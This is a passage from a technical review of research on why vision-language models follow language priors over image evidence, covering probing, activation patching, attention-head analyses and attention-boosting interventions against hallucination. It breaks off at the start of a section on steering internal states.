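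The measurements give a lower bound of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound is loose because highlighting hardly changed the probe's results. In a series of tests on LLaVA, highlighting raised detections only from 86.5% to 88.8%, so the true share could be as high as 97%.

### What could make the estimate too high

The language prior itself could make the assumption behind the lower bound fail. If a table is so small in the photograph that the encoder captures its shape but not its material, the image tokens might still rank "wood" above "glass" because tables are usually wooden. If the table is wooden, the probe would then indicate evidence for the right answer even though the encoder never captured the material. Noise over the table hides its shape too, so this kind of false alarm disappears from the obscured images, and $d_-$ understates how often it happens in the originals.

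The effect could be large. If the probe never missed real evidence but also reported it in half of the errors that had none, it would report evidence in 80% of errors when only 60% contained it ($0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$), well below the supposed minimum of 75%. Conflict images would help because their correct answer is the untypical one.

The probe also has an easier task than the model. It is given the object's box and the correct answer, and only has to judge whether the tokens in the box support that answer. The model has to find the object in a photograph, among more than 17 objects on average, and then choose from up to 15 options. For a reddish-orange light, the probe might accept both "red" and "orange". Running the probe on the model's wrong answers would show how often it accepts those too.

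Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels rather than the model. To get short lists of options, the researchers merged VAW's finer labels, so that beige objects count as white and octagonal ones as triangular. A model that calls a beige wall brown is therefore marked wrong. The probe was trained on the merged labels and may have learned to classify the wall as white, in which case the error would be counted as unused evidence even though the label is at fault. LLaVA's error rate in the tests with altered images was 39.2% even before any alteration, which is high for such simple questions, and ambiguous labels like these are a plausible contributor.

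Boosting attention to the object corrected about twice as many of the errors with detected evidence as of those without, which is some evidence that what the probe detects is relevant to the model's answers. So "mostly unused" seems a fair reading for colour, material and shape, though the exact percentages are less certain. Veikherman and colleagues say the method would need extending to cover counting and spatial relations, because detecting a cat and a dog doesn't establish which is on the left.

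### Counts that a probe can read

Probes can recover counts as well. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, tested four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on simple computer-made images of one to nine objects on a white background. Most of their probes recovered the true count from the last position of the prompt with an F1 score above 80%. The true count also became readable at earlier layers than the model's own answer did. The probes were nearly perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B, but that model made few mistakes on these images, so we can learn little about its errors from this result.

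To test whether this information affects the answer, the researchers shifted the model's internal state from the probe's direction for the model's count towards its direction for the true count. Accuracy rose on all four synthetic datasets, whereas shifts in random directions lowered it, so the probe's directions do influence the answer. But the researchers had to supply the true count to choose the direction, and pushing a model towards "seven" when the answer is seven would raise accuracy even if the model hadn't encoded the true count. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model had encoded the right count but failed to use it.

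Training only the part of the model after the image tokens avoids this problem. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that counts read from a Qwen model's image tokens gave the right dominant colour for 83.3% of objects, compared with 18.0% for the model's direct answers. Training the language model alone, with the encoder and connector frozen, also worked well, so the image tokens must have carried much of the necessary information. But both the readout and the retrained model had learned from 800 examples. The original model may never have learned to extract these counts, which is a different problem from extracting them and then answering from the prior.

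Another approach is to ask the model for the evidence. *See, Think, Use* (2026) describes a test in which the model draws a box around every instance of the object it has to count. The model also answers the question from a written description instead of the image. If it draws five boxes around the legs of a puma but answers "four", it has probably found the fifth leg and failed to use it. If it also fails with a correct description, its vision isn't the only problem. The test doesn't require access to internal states, so it would work on closed models that can draw boxes. For counting questions, though, it checks only the number of boxes, not whether they are in the right places.

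### Not recognising what is there

A model can also fail to recognise something it sees clearly. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked four open models factual questions about landmarks, celebrities, plants and animals. They then checked whether the model recognised the subject, counting it as recognised only if the model said "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones. One model said the Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, was in Beijing, and the check showed that it had mistaken the palace for the Forbidden City. In another case, the model recognised a moth but got its native range wrong.

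All four models made both kinds of error. The palace error is hard to classify as either missing or unused evidence, because the image tokens may have captured every roof and gate but the model may have been unable to connect them with the name. For the moth, the visual part may have worked perfectly, and the language model may have lacked the fact.

### Details too small for the image tokens

The best evidence for perceptual limits comes from small details. Models often answer correctly after zooming in, but a zoom does several things at once. It removes the surroundings, spreads the region over more image tokens and, if the model had shrunk the photograph, supplies new pixels. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For questions that a model got wrong at first and right after a zoom,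 they tested which more limited kinds of help would have been enough.

The table shows the percentage of these errors that each kind of help fixed on two fine-detail benchmarks, when the first view had at most half as many pixels as the original. The numbers in brackets are for the same operation on a random region of equal size.

| Help given | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
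| The region's existing image tokens, repeated | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| The region's existing image tokens alone | 13 (7) | 21 (14) | 25 (14) |
| The first view with everything else masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| The same pixels, cropped but not enlarged | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| The same pixels, cropped and enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

Enlarging the crop adds no information, since every pixel was already in the first view. It only spreads the detail over more image tokens, but it fixed about two thirds or more of the errors. In one example, a person can see a purple object in the small crop, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the colour only after the crop was enlarged.

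So the pixels usually contained the evidence, but the image tokens did not carry it in a form the model could read. The tokens may still have contained it, because a language model that couldn't extract the detail the first time might fail again when given the same tokens, and a trained probe might do better. Running VELens on these errors would help determine whether the tokens had lost the evidence, but nobody has done this.

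Fixing some errors required pixels that the first view lacked. This was true of 23 to 50% of errors, depending on the benchmark, when the first view had 1/17 as many pixels as the original image, and of 12 to 23% when it had 1/4 as many. But zooming in raised the two Qwen models' accuracy on one benchmark by 11 to 15 points even when the first view was at full resolution, where zooming can't add pixels.

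These percentages and the VELens estimates describe different errors, so they don't contradict each other. Ge and colleagues included only errors that zooming in can fix, on questions that depend on small details, which favours perceptual causes. Veikherman and colleagues asked about basic attributes that a few patches can often reveal. In their tests, shape, which requires seeing an object's whole outline, was harder to detect than colour or material. Missing an extra stripe on a shoe or a fifth leg on a distant animal is closer to the errors that Ge and colleagues studied, so a model that miscounts may not have encoded the extra stripe or leg as clearly as it would the colour of a blue banana.

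## Where in the network is the choice between image and prior made?

Researchers haven't found a single place in the network where the model chooses between image and prior, but they have traced fairly well how evidence from the image reaches the answer. In most of the open models tested, this evidence stays in the image tokens for about the first half of the network. It reaches the answer position between roughly the middle and three quarters of the way through, and attention heads, mostly in the later layers, turn it into support for a particular word. In most of these studies, researchers change the model's internal states and check what happens to the answer.

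### Three tools and one blue banana

Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B sees the blue banana and favours "blue" over "yellow" by a margin of 2. Activation patching can show which positions carry the evidence for "blue" at a given layer. One first runs the model on a grey copy of the photograph and saves its internal states. Say the margin falls to −1. One then runs the model on the original photograph, but at one layer overwrites the residual stream at some positions, such as the image tokens, with the saved states from the grey copy. The remaining layers finish the computation as usual. The patch reproduces this share of the drop:

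$$r = \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{grey}}}$$

If the patched run ends with a margin of −0.7, then $r = 2.7/3 = 0.9$. At that layer, the image tokens carried 90% of what the grey copy lacks.

Patching only finds the states that carry the difference between two runs, so the choice of donor, the run that supplies the replacement states, matters a great deal. A grey copy of the image removes the colour, while a photograph of a yellow banana adds evidence for the other answer. The donor run can also use the same blue banana with a different question, which changes the task rather than the image.

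Ablation removes a component's contribution instead. Researchers set the output of an attention head at the answer position to zero, or to its average over many images, and check whether "blue" still scores highest. Using the average disrupts the model less, because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Even if "blue" still scores highest, the head may have contributed, since other heads can supply the same evidence.

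Direct logit attribution needs no intervention. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, which processes every position separately. The final residual stream at the answer position is the sum of everything these components added there, plus the vector the position started with. The margin therefore splits into one term per component:

$$m = \sum_c (w_{\text{blue}} - w_{\text{yellow}}) \cdot \tilde{o}_c$$

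Here $w_{\text{blue}}$ and $w_{\text{yellow}}$ are the two words' rows in the output head, and $\tilde{o}_c$ is the output of component $c$, rescaled the same way the final normalisation rescales the whole sum. A head with a term of +0.3 pushes the output towards "blue" by 0.3 logits. But a head that carries the colour to another position, or changes what a later head attends to, can be essential even if its term is zero.

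### From the image tokens to the answer position

Vankadaru and DuTell took pictures of implausible scenes from WHOOPS-AHA and patched activations from grey copies of them into eleven open models. They divided each network into eight bands of layers and patched each band at either the image tokens or the answer position. In the first band, the whole effect came from patching the image tokens. In the last bands, it came from patching the answer position, though less completely in Emu3, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3. The answer position's effect overtook that of the image tokens at between 53% of the network's depth (Llama 3.2 Vision) and 74% (Fuyu).

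The curves had to cross somewhere, because patching every image token at the start is nearly the same as showing the model the grey picture, and patching the answer position at the end replaces the state from which the model reads its answer. The useful information is where they cross and how gradually. LLaVA-1.5-7B was also patched one layer at a time.

| Layer (of 32) | Share of the effect at the image tokens | Share at the answer position |
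|---|---|---|
| 12 | 92% | 2% |
| 16 | 79% | 14% |
| 20 | 45% | 44% |
| 21 | 31% | 59% |
| 24 | 18% | 72% |
| 28 | 7% | 88% |
| 31 | 0% | 98% |

So the evidence moves over more than ten layers. The timing fits two earlier results. Wang and colleagues found that object words in this model attend mostly to the image in layers 20 to 27. According to Long and colleagues, the image starts to affect the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B differently for image-dependent questions at layers 18 to 20 of 28, and that model crosses at 73%.

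The crossing depth varies with the donor image, however. When Vankadaru and DuTell used ViLP's picture of the expected answer as the donor instead of a grey copy, the crossing came later in all eight models they tested, at 59 to 82% of depth. Llama 3.2 Vision's crossing moved from 53% to 72%, and its rank went from earliest of the eight to fifth. Perhaps colour is available to later positions sooner than object identity.

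Image evidence takes much the same route through the network when it agrees with the model's prior as when it conflicts with it. On pictures that agreed with the prior, the crossing fell in the same band or the one next to it in all nine models compared. There were few such pictures (19 for LLaVA-1.5-7B), so the test could have missed a modest difference, but there is no sign that a conflict activates a separate mechanism. The curves also crossed on ViLP pictures where the prior won, and in seven of the eight models they crossed slightly later than on pictures where the image won. The curves plot shares of each picture's own effect, so they show that image evidence takes the same route when the prior wins, but they don't show whether as much of it arrives.

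Removing directions from the residual stream gives similar results. In three LLaVA models, researchers projected out the 256 directions, out of 4,096, along which the image tokens vary most, at three layers in the second half of the network. This reversed 34 to 42% of image wins but only 3 to 5% of prior wins. Doing the same at the answer position reversed at least as large a share of prior wins as of image wins. The image tokens thus carry mainly information that favors the image's answer, while the answer position carries information favoring both answers. Four of six models with other designs passed the same set of tests.

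### Detours through the question

According to Vankadaru and DuTell's summary of earlier information-flow studies, the route image information takes to the last position, where the model produces its answer, can depend on the task. It can go there directly, or it can move first to the words of the question and then, in the middle layers, to the last position. In some natively multimodal models, it passes through a single gate token.

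Their own experiments measured the detour by treating the question's words as a third site. With a grey donor, patching these words alone reproduced at most 6% of the effect in Fuyu, 13% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 40% in LFM2-VL-3B, a small model that mostly uses convolutions instead of attention. With ViLP's paired pictures, the peak ranged from 4% in Fuyu to 60% in Gemma-3-12B, where this patching reversed up to 71% of image wins. Size may matter too, since with the same pictures the peak was 23% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 38% in the 13-billion-parameter version.

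In the middle layers, the shares of the three sites often add up to more than 100%, because copies of the same evidence can be at several sites while it moves between them, so it is hard to assign the evidence to just one. Patching also treats all the positions of a site as one, so it wouldn't reveal a gate token among them.

### The contest at the answer position

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied the logit lens to the answer position at every layer to compare the image's answer with the prior's. They define the crossover layer as the first layer at which the image's answer has the higher logit and still has it at the next layer. On recoloured objects, the average crossover came after 36% of the layers in DeepSeek-Janus and 71% in Qwen2-VL, with the other eight models in between.

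An early crossover doesn't make a model more reliable. LLaVA-OneVision crossed at 60% of depth and favoured the image's colour in 96% of cases, while InternVL2 crossed at 66% and did so in only 58%. The order of the models also changed when the question was about size. But the size results are uncertain, because replacing "Which is bigger?" with "Which is smaller?" reduced agreement to about chance, so the models may have been responding to a keyword.

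The researchers also report that crossovers come earlier in larger models. For colour, this is true of InternVL2 (from 66% to 37%) and Qwen2-VL (from 71% to 57%), but in LLaVA-1.5 the crossover comes later in the larger model (from 42% to 52%).

These crossovers are hard to reconcile with the patching results. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image's colour took the lead at layer 13.5 on average. But when Vankadaru and DuTell patched this model one layer at a time, the answer position carried only 3 or 4% of the image's effect at layers 13 and 14. The two experiments used different pictures, and a plain colour on a white background may reach the answer position at an earlier layer than an odd detail in a busy scene. The lens is also unreliable at these early layers. If the logits of "blue" and "yellow" are both close to noise at layer 13, "blue" will sometimes lead for two layers by chance, and a rule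 that looks for the first lead will count this as a crossover.

Sometimes neither of the two words is a likely next word. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the image's colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at the last layer, presumably because the answers began with other words, such as "The". This may be why InternVL2 favoured the image's colour in only 58% of cases by this measure, although 83.6% of its answers were right in the same study's later tests on a subset of the pictures.

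### Why patching the last position changed almost nothing

To test whether the layers around the crossover matter, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the blue banana and patched in states from the ordinary yellow one. Replacing the states at all positions switched 60 to 84% of answers from the image's colour to the prior's. Replacing only the state at the last position, where text-only models are usually patched, switched 0 to 1%.

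The larger number doesn't show that the crossover layer is special. Once every position at some layer holds the yellow banana's states, the remaining layers compute exactly what they would for a yellow banana, so the model has to begin its answer as it would for that picture, whichever layer is chosen. The researchers also stress that no answer switched towards the image's colour, but this is expected, because a donor that shows a yellow banana gives the model no reason to answer "blue".

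Partial patches are more useful. The table shows how many of 100 answers switched.

| Model | All positions patched | Only image tokens patched |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 |

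Patching only the text tokens switched 0 to 2% of answers, so in most models nearly all the usable evidence was still in the image tokens at the patched layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, some of the information about "blue" seems to have moved out of the image tokens by then, enough to keep the answer unchanged in a number of cases when only the image tokens were patched.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching the last position fails in vision-language models. Patching too early explains this better than their conclusion that visual information is spread over many tokens. In their examples, they patched layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 19 in InternVL2 and layer 18 in Qwen2-VL, all slightly before the average crossover. After a patch overwrites the answer position at layer 12, the image tokens still contain the information that the banana is blue, and attention heads in later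 layers can read it again.

The layer-by-layer patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B support this explanation. At layer 12, the answer position carried 2% of the effect, so overwriting it there should change almost nothing. The evidence was initially spread over hundreds of image tokens, but by layer 28 the answer position alone carried 88% of the effect.

Layer 18 of 28 isn't especially early, so the explanation needs one more step for Qwen2-VL. In the related Qwen2.5-VL, the answer position carried 28% of the grey effect in layers 16 to 19. But an answer switches only if the margin changes sign, and a patch that moves the margin a quarter of the distance usually won't change the answer. Counting switched answers can therefore miss a partial transfer.

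Models differ in how late in the network they can still re-read the image. With the paired ViLP pictures, Emu3's image tokens still carried 54% of the effect in the last band of layers, compared with 6% in InstructBLIP-7B. A more direct test would overwrite the answer position at the crossover and then block its attention to the image in all later layers. If re-reading preserves the original answer, the patch should change the answer once that attention is blocked.

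### Three sets of attention heads

Positions exchange information only through attention, so some attention heads must carry the evidence to the answer position. Three studies focus on different heads. Ortu and colleagues describe two opposing sets, one supporting the image's answer and the other the prior's. Vankadaru and DuTell describe only heads that support the image's answer. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) look for heads that the model needs to answer from general knowledge.

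| | Ortu and colleagues | Vankadaru and DuTell | Lietzow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Complete a sentence about an implausible scene | The same | Say what colour an object is "here" or "usually" |
| Pictures kept | The prior wins without the image | The same | The model answers both questions correctly |
| How they chose heads | How often a head's output favours each answer | Direct logit attribution towards the image's answer | Effect of swapping a head's output between the two questions |
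| Number of heads | 20 on each side | 20 | 8 to 24 |
| Intervention | Scale attention weights | Replace outputs with their averages | Set outputs to zero |

In LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma-3-12B, Ortu and colleagues found that most attention heads did not consistently favour either the image's answer or the prior's, and that those that did were concentrated in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favoured the image's answer gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with under 30% for the 20 that most favoured the prior's answer and 22% for the average head. When the researchers reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text, the share of answers that followed the prior rose from 27% to 74%. Doing the same to 100 random heads made little difference.

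The experiment doesn't show how much each group contributed, because both changed at once. Vankadaru and DuTell isolated the image's contribution through ablation. They used half of the conflicts to choose 20 heads, then ablated those heads on the other half. In seven of eight architectures, this reversed between 4% (Idefics2) and 25% (Emu3) of the answers that had followed the image, while ablating random heads from the same layers never reversed more than 6.5%. Most of the chosen heads lie after the crossing.

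The heads matter, but 75 to 96% of image wins remain without them. Either many other heads carry the same evidence, or the image usually won by a large enough margin to withstand the ablation. In Gemma-3-12B, ablation reversed only 1.8% of image wins, although Ortu and colleagues could raise the same model's share of prior answers to as much as 83%. Perhaps most of that effect came from the heads that favor the prior. The two studies also used different interventions, and scaling attention can have a stronger effect than replacing 20 head outputs with their averages.

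The two studies also disagree about whether these heads deal specifically with conflicts. Ortu and colleagues suppressed the image attention of their image-favouring heads on POPE's questions about whether an object is present, and accuracy didn't change. They conclude that the model uses these heads only when image and knowledge conflict. But Vankadaru and DuTell found that ablating the heads they had identified lowered the margin about as much when the picture agreed with the prior as when it conflicted.

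The second result is more convincing because POPE requires a different kind of answer from the conflict set, as well as having no conflict. A head that adds support for "sun" at the answer position may have no part in producing "yes". Accuracy can also stay the same while the margin shrinks. The heads look more like part of the model's ordinary mechanism for naming what is in the picture.

### Heads for answering from knowledge

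Lietzow and colleagues asked models two questions about each picture of a recoloured object in Visual CounterFact. The correct answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is the colour in the image, while the correct answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is the colour expected from the prior. As in earlier work on this dataset, models often answered the second question with the image's colour. On the recoloured pictures, five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters answered the "usually" question correctly in 18 to 56% of cases.

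For each model, the researchers kept only the pictures on which it answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of 467. They then swapped each head's output at the answer position between the two questions and measured how far the answer shifted. Between 2.5 and 4.8% of heads had unusually large effects, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Setting the main group of heads to zero changed 68 to 96% of the knowledge-based answers to the colour in the image, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers to the "here" question.

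The group contains two kinds of head. A few late heads write colours directly into the answer. Applying the model's output layer to the difference between such a head's outputs under the two questions puts the picture's colour among the top 20 words in over 80% of cases. Most of the others write no colour but still affect the answer. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, many of these heads shift attention from the image to the text when the question contains "usually". In PaliGemma, they attend to the image about equally under both questions, but the information they pass on changes. Direct logit attribution would miss most heads that only redirect information, which is one reason the three studies identify different sets of heads.

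Models also differ in how much they depend on individual heads. Removing one head in PaliGemma-3B flipped 58.7% of the knowledge-based answers, while removing any single head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B flipped at most 9.4%.

### Is the image the default?

From these results, Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with knowledge. They also cite the layer-by-layer patches as support. When they moved the answer position's state from the "here" run into the "usually" run, half of the answers flipped 3 to 19 layers earlier than with the reverse patch. They take this to mean that visual information is available before knowledge.

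The patch may have moved the instruction rather than the colour. The two measurements differ most in LLaVA-NeXT, where the patch from the "here" run flipped 50% of the answers at layer 12, but the answer position carried only 3% of the image's effect in layers 8 to 11 and 15% in layers 12 to 15, according to Vankadaru and DuTell's grey-copy patches. Those patches used different pictures, so the comparison is rough. Still, a state with so little colour information is unlikely to have flipped half the answers by supplying the colour. More likely, it caused later layers to read the colour from the image.

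The choice of heads raises a similar problem. Swapping head outputs between the "here" and "usually" questions finds heads that respond to the difference between those words. Heads that read the colour in the same way under both questions hardly change between the runs, so the method misses them. It isn't surprising, then, that ablating the selected heads mostly damages the answer that depends on "usually".

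As a check, the researchers kept the question fixed and chose heads by swapping their outputs between the ordinary and the recoloured picture. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed when they ablated each set of heads.

| Model | Heads chosen by question: knowledge answers | Heads chosen by question: image answers | Heads chosen by picture: knowledge answers | Heads chosen by picture: image answers |
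|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues compare the last column with the first and correctly point out that image answers are still harder to break. In three of the five models, however, the second set of heads is needed for a larger share of image answers than of knowledge answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, these heads are needed for 40.6% of the image answers and almost none of the knowledge answers. So image answers also depend on particular heads, though they seem to have more backups.

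In Vankadaru and DuTell's experiment, the prior looks like the default, since the model answers from it when the image-writing heads are removed. Which source appears to be the default depends partly on which heads researchers remove and which question they ask.

A repeat on WHOOPS pictures shows that the effect is not limited to colour words. The procedure selected nearly all of the same heads, and ablating the newly chosen set flipped 38 to 59% of knowledge-based answers and 4 to 14% of image-based ones. The samples were small, with 17 to 33 pictures per model, and the repeat again contrasted two questions. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts, and propose asking both questions about both pictures to separate the effects.

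The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that models rely on a small set of attention heads to answer a general-knowledge question when shown a conspicuously recoloured object. Without those heads, they answer with the colour in the image. The study doesn't show whether the same heads cause the prior to override the image, because it excluded every picture on which a model answered the "here" question from its prior.

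### When the prompt contradicts the image

The prior can also come from a false statement in the prompt, and models may handle this kind of conflict quite differently. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, introduces a set of pictures paired with contradictory text. LLaVA-1.6 followed the image in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 80.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT, followed the image in 74% of Vankadaru and DuTell's conflicts. The variants and tasks may differ, but a model that usually follows the image over its learned expectations can apparently still follow false text in the prompt.

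In the workshop study, the logit lens showed LLaVA's answer stabilizing in the middle of the network, while Qwen's switched sharply in the late layers. Replacing the MLP outputs around these points flipped 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers and 23.4% of LLaVA's. The study attributes the difference to a mechanism concentrated in Qwen and distributed in LLaVA. However, the difference may also reflect how strongly each model favored the text. Qwen followed the text in less than a fifth of cases, and may have done so by narrow margins that were easy to flip. LLaVA followed it nearly every time, probably often by a wide margin.

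The study also found that the MLPs enforce the language prior only when conflicting text has activated it. Work on stored knowledge broadly agrees. Ortu and colleagues found that in LLaVA-NeXT, attention outputs tended to favour the image's answer and MLP outputs the prior's, most strongly at the last layer. Lietzow and colleagues found MLPs that promoted the knowledge-based answer only in the two Qwen models, where ablating them flipped 74% and 29% of those answers. They suggest that MLPs amplify knowledge after the attention heads have selected it as the source.

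When a false premise comes from the prompt, some heads also drive hallucinations while others resist them. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) separates the two groups using path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only a component's influence along a chosen path. These needn't be the heads that carry stored knowledge about bananas, since the conflict is with a sentence in the prompt.

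### Questioning the model in stages

Another approach breaks the task into smaller questions instead of examining the network's internals. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a blank in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the picture, the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball, but the text alone suggests volleyball. The researchers then asked the models whether soccer is being played in the image, who is playing which game, and whether the women are playing volleyball.

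When models kept the wrong word suggested by the text, they had usually still recognised the right activity. Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the first kind of question correctly in 64 to 93% of these cases and the second in 74 to 89%. They rejected the false alternative in only 16 to 30%, compared with 53 to 61% when they had used the image to correct the word. Fang and colleagues infer that failing to exclude misleading cues is a critical step in language bias.

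The design may make that step look worse than it is. The correct answer is "yes" to the first two kinds of question and "no" to the third, so a model that tends to say "yes" will fail only the third. This tendency alone doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two groups of captions. But a question about women playing volleyball also states what the prior suggests, so a wrong "yes" could be another instance of the same bias rather than an earlier step that causes it.

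Even when a model answered all these questions correctly, 2 to 10% of its completions were wrong. These cases resemble the blue banana because the model can report the evidence when asked but doesn't use it in its answer. The researchers also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing what they described, for instance from "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her", and in some cases this changed the completion. They selected these examples deliberately, so the results show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

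Fang and colleagues use their stages to divide up the task and don't claim that the network goes through them in that order. We therefore can't match a failure at the third stage to a layer, or a late crossover to a stage. But the questions don't require access to the weights, so researchers could use them to test frontier models, whose internal routes outsiders can't patch or ablate.

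## Can an intervention make the model rely on the image again?

Researchers can make an open model rely more on the image by changing its attention weights, individual heads, internal states, output probabilities or prompt. Each method corrects some answers, but most also make some correct answers wrong, and on ordinary photographs the losses can outweigh the gains. The largest improvements on conflict images so far come from changing the prompt, which doesn't require access to the weights.

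### Turning up attention to the image

The simplest remedy is to give image tokens more attention. PAI raises it for all of them, whereas Arif, Dip and colleagues (2025), in *PAINT*, raise it for two groups that they find with the vision encoder's own attention. Local tokens are the quarter of patches that receive the most attention in the encoder's first layer, such as a bird's eyes and beak. Summary tokens are the quarter that receive the most in its last layer, often background patches where the encoder has stored information about the whole picture. For each of these tokens, the method changes the attention score $s_j$ before the softmax:

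$$s_j \leftarrow s_j + \alpha\,|s_j|$$

The factor $\alpha$ is 0.7 for local tokens and 0.4 for summary tokens. The absolute value ensures that negative scores rise too. With $\alpha = 0.7$, a score of 5 becomes 8.5. Because the softmax is exponential, this multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by about 33.

On 500 COCO photographs, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 46.2% to 17.6%, compared with 24.6% for PAI. F1, which here presumably combines precision with the share of real objects mentioned, fell from 75.9 to 71.8. If precision is one minus the rate of hallucinated mentions, the captions named about 57% of the real objects, down from about 68%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from naming fewer objects.

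The method is also fragile, as Arif and colleagues found when they varied $\alpha$ for the local tokens.

| Factor $\alpha$ | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | F1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.4 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| 0.7 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 179.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 51.1 | 41.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |

The intervention is useful only at settings between those that have no effect and those that ruin the caption. Even at 0.7, captions are almost twice as long as at 0.5 but have a lower F1, perhaps because the model has started to repeat itself. The tuning results may contain a copying error, since the published figures for summary tokens at factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are identical to those for local tokens at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

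Fazli and colleagues boost attention only when the model is unsure. They first measure how each head spreads its attention over a black picture, and use this to even out the same bias on real pictures. Then, if the most likely next token has a probability $p_t$ below 0.25, they multiply the scores of the image tokens by

$$\lambda_t = p_t + 1.5\,(1 - p_t)$$

and run the step again. With that threshold, $\lambda_t$ always lies between 1.375 and 1.5, so the model's confidence mostly decides when to boost, not by how much. Multiplying a negative score by 1.5 also lowers it, a problem that the absolute value in PAINT avoids.

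The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 55.2% to 39.2% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 55.6% to 37.4% in InstructBLIP, and the captions still named as many real objects as before. But they were also about a fifth shorter, and shortening a caption by itself removes late words, where hallucinations are common. On AMBER's longer descriptions, the share of responses with a hallucination roughly halved, but the share of objects mentioned fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. The boost required a second pass for 14% of tokens. Evening out the attention too strongly often damaged the text.

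### Adjusting individual heads

Twenty attention heads write much of the image's answer at the answer position, so Vankadaru and DuTell tried amplifying them. For a head with output $o$ and average output $\bar{o}$, they tripled the deviation from the average:

$$o' = \bar{o} + 3\,(o - \bar{o})$$

Amplifying the chosen heads was tested in nine models on WHOOPS-AHA pictures that weren't used to choose them. Of the answers that had followed the language prior, 12 to 33% changed to follow the image. In eight of the models, this worked better than amplifying random heads from the same layers. But on ViLP, the chosen heads beat random ones in only five models, and amplifying them lost more of the answers that already followed the image than the researchers had set as acceptable beforehand.

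Such losses matter because image wins are much more common than prior wins in these models. If a model has 300 image wins and 100 prior wins, an intervention that recovers a quarter of the prior wins but loses a tenth of the image wins gains 25 answers and loses 30.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, turn down the text instead. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it splits exactly into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens:

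$$o = o_{\text{image}} + o_{\text{text}}$$

To estimate what each part does for the word the model is about to write, they take the gradient $g$ of that word's log probability with respect to the head's output:

$$\Delta_{\text{image}} \approx g \cdot o_{\text{image}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{text}} \approx g \cdot o_{\text{text}}$$

One gradient calculation covers all the heads. In heads where the text part supports the word and the image part opposes it, the method multiplies the text part by a factor between 0 and 0.5. In heads where the reverse is true, the factor is between 0.5 and 1. The method adjusts only the few heads of each kind in which the image has the least influence relative to the text, and it leaves the image part unchanged.

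This method has the best balance of gains and losses among the captioning methods described here. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.8% to 34.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.2% to 32.4% in Qwen-VL-Chat. The captions were slightly longer and named at least as many real objects. The main drawback is that each token took 139 milliseconds instead of 61.

It is less clear why the method works. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted only the heads in which the text opposed the current word, the share of captions with a hallucination still fell to 35.2%. Turning down the text in those heads should make the model more likely to keep the word it already favoured, even if that word is a hallucination. So cutting off the prior's support for wrong words can't be the whole explanation. Text positions can also carry information the model has copied from the image, so the text part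 of a head isn't purely language prior. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't help when both parts share the same bias or when the model has misperceived the image.

### Steering the internal states

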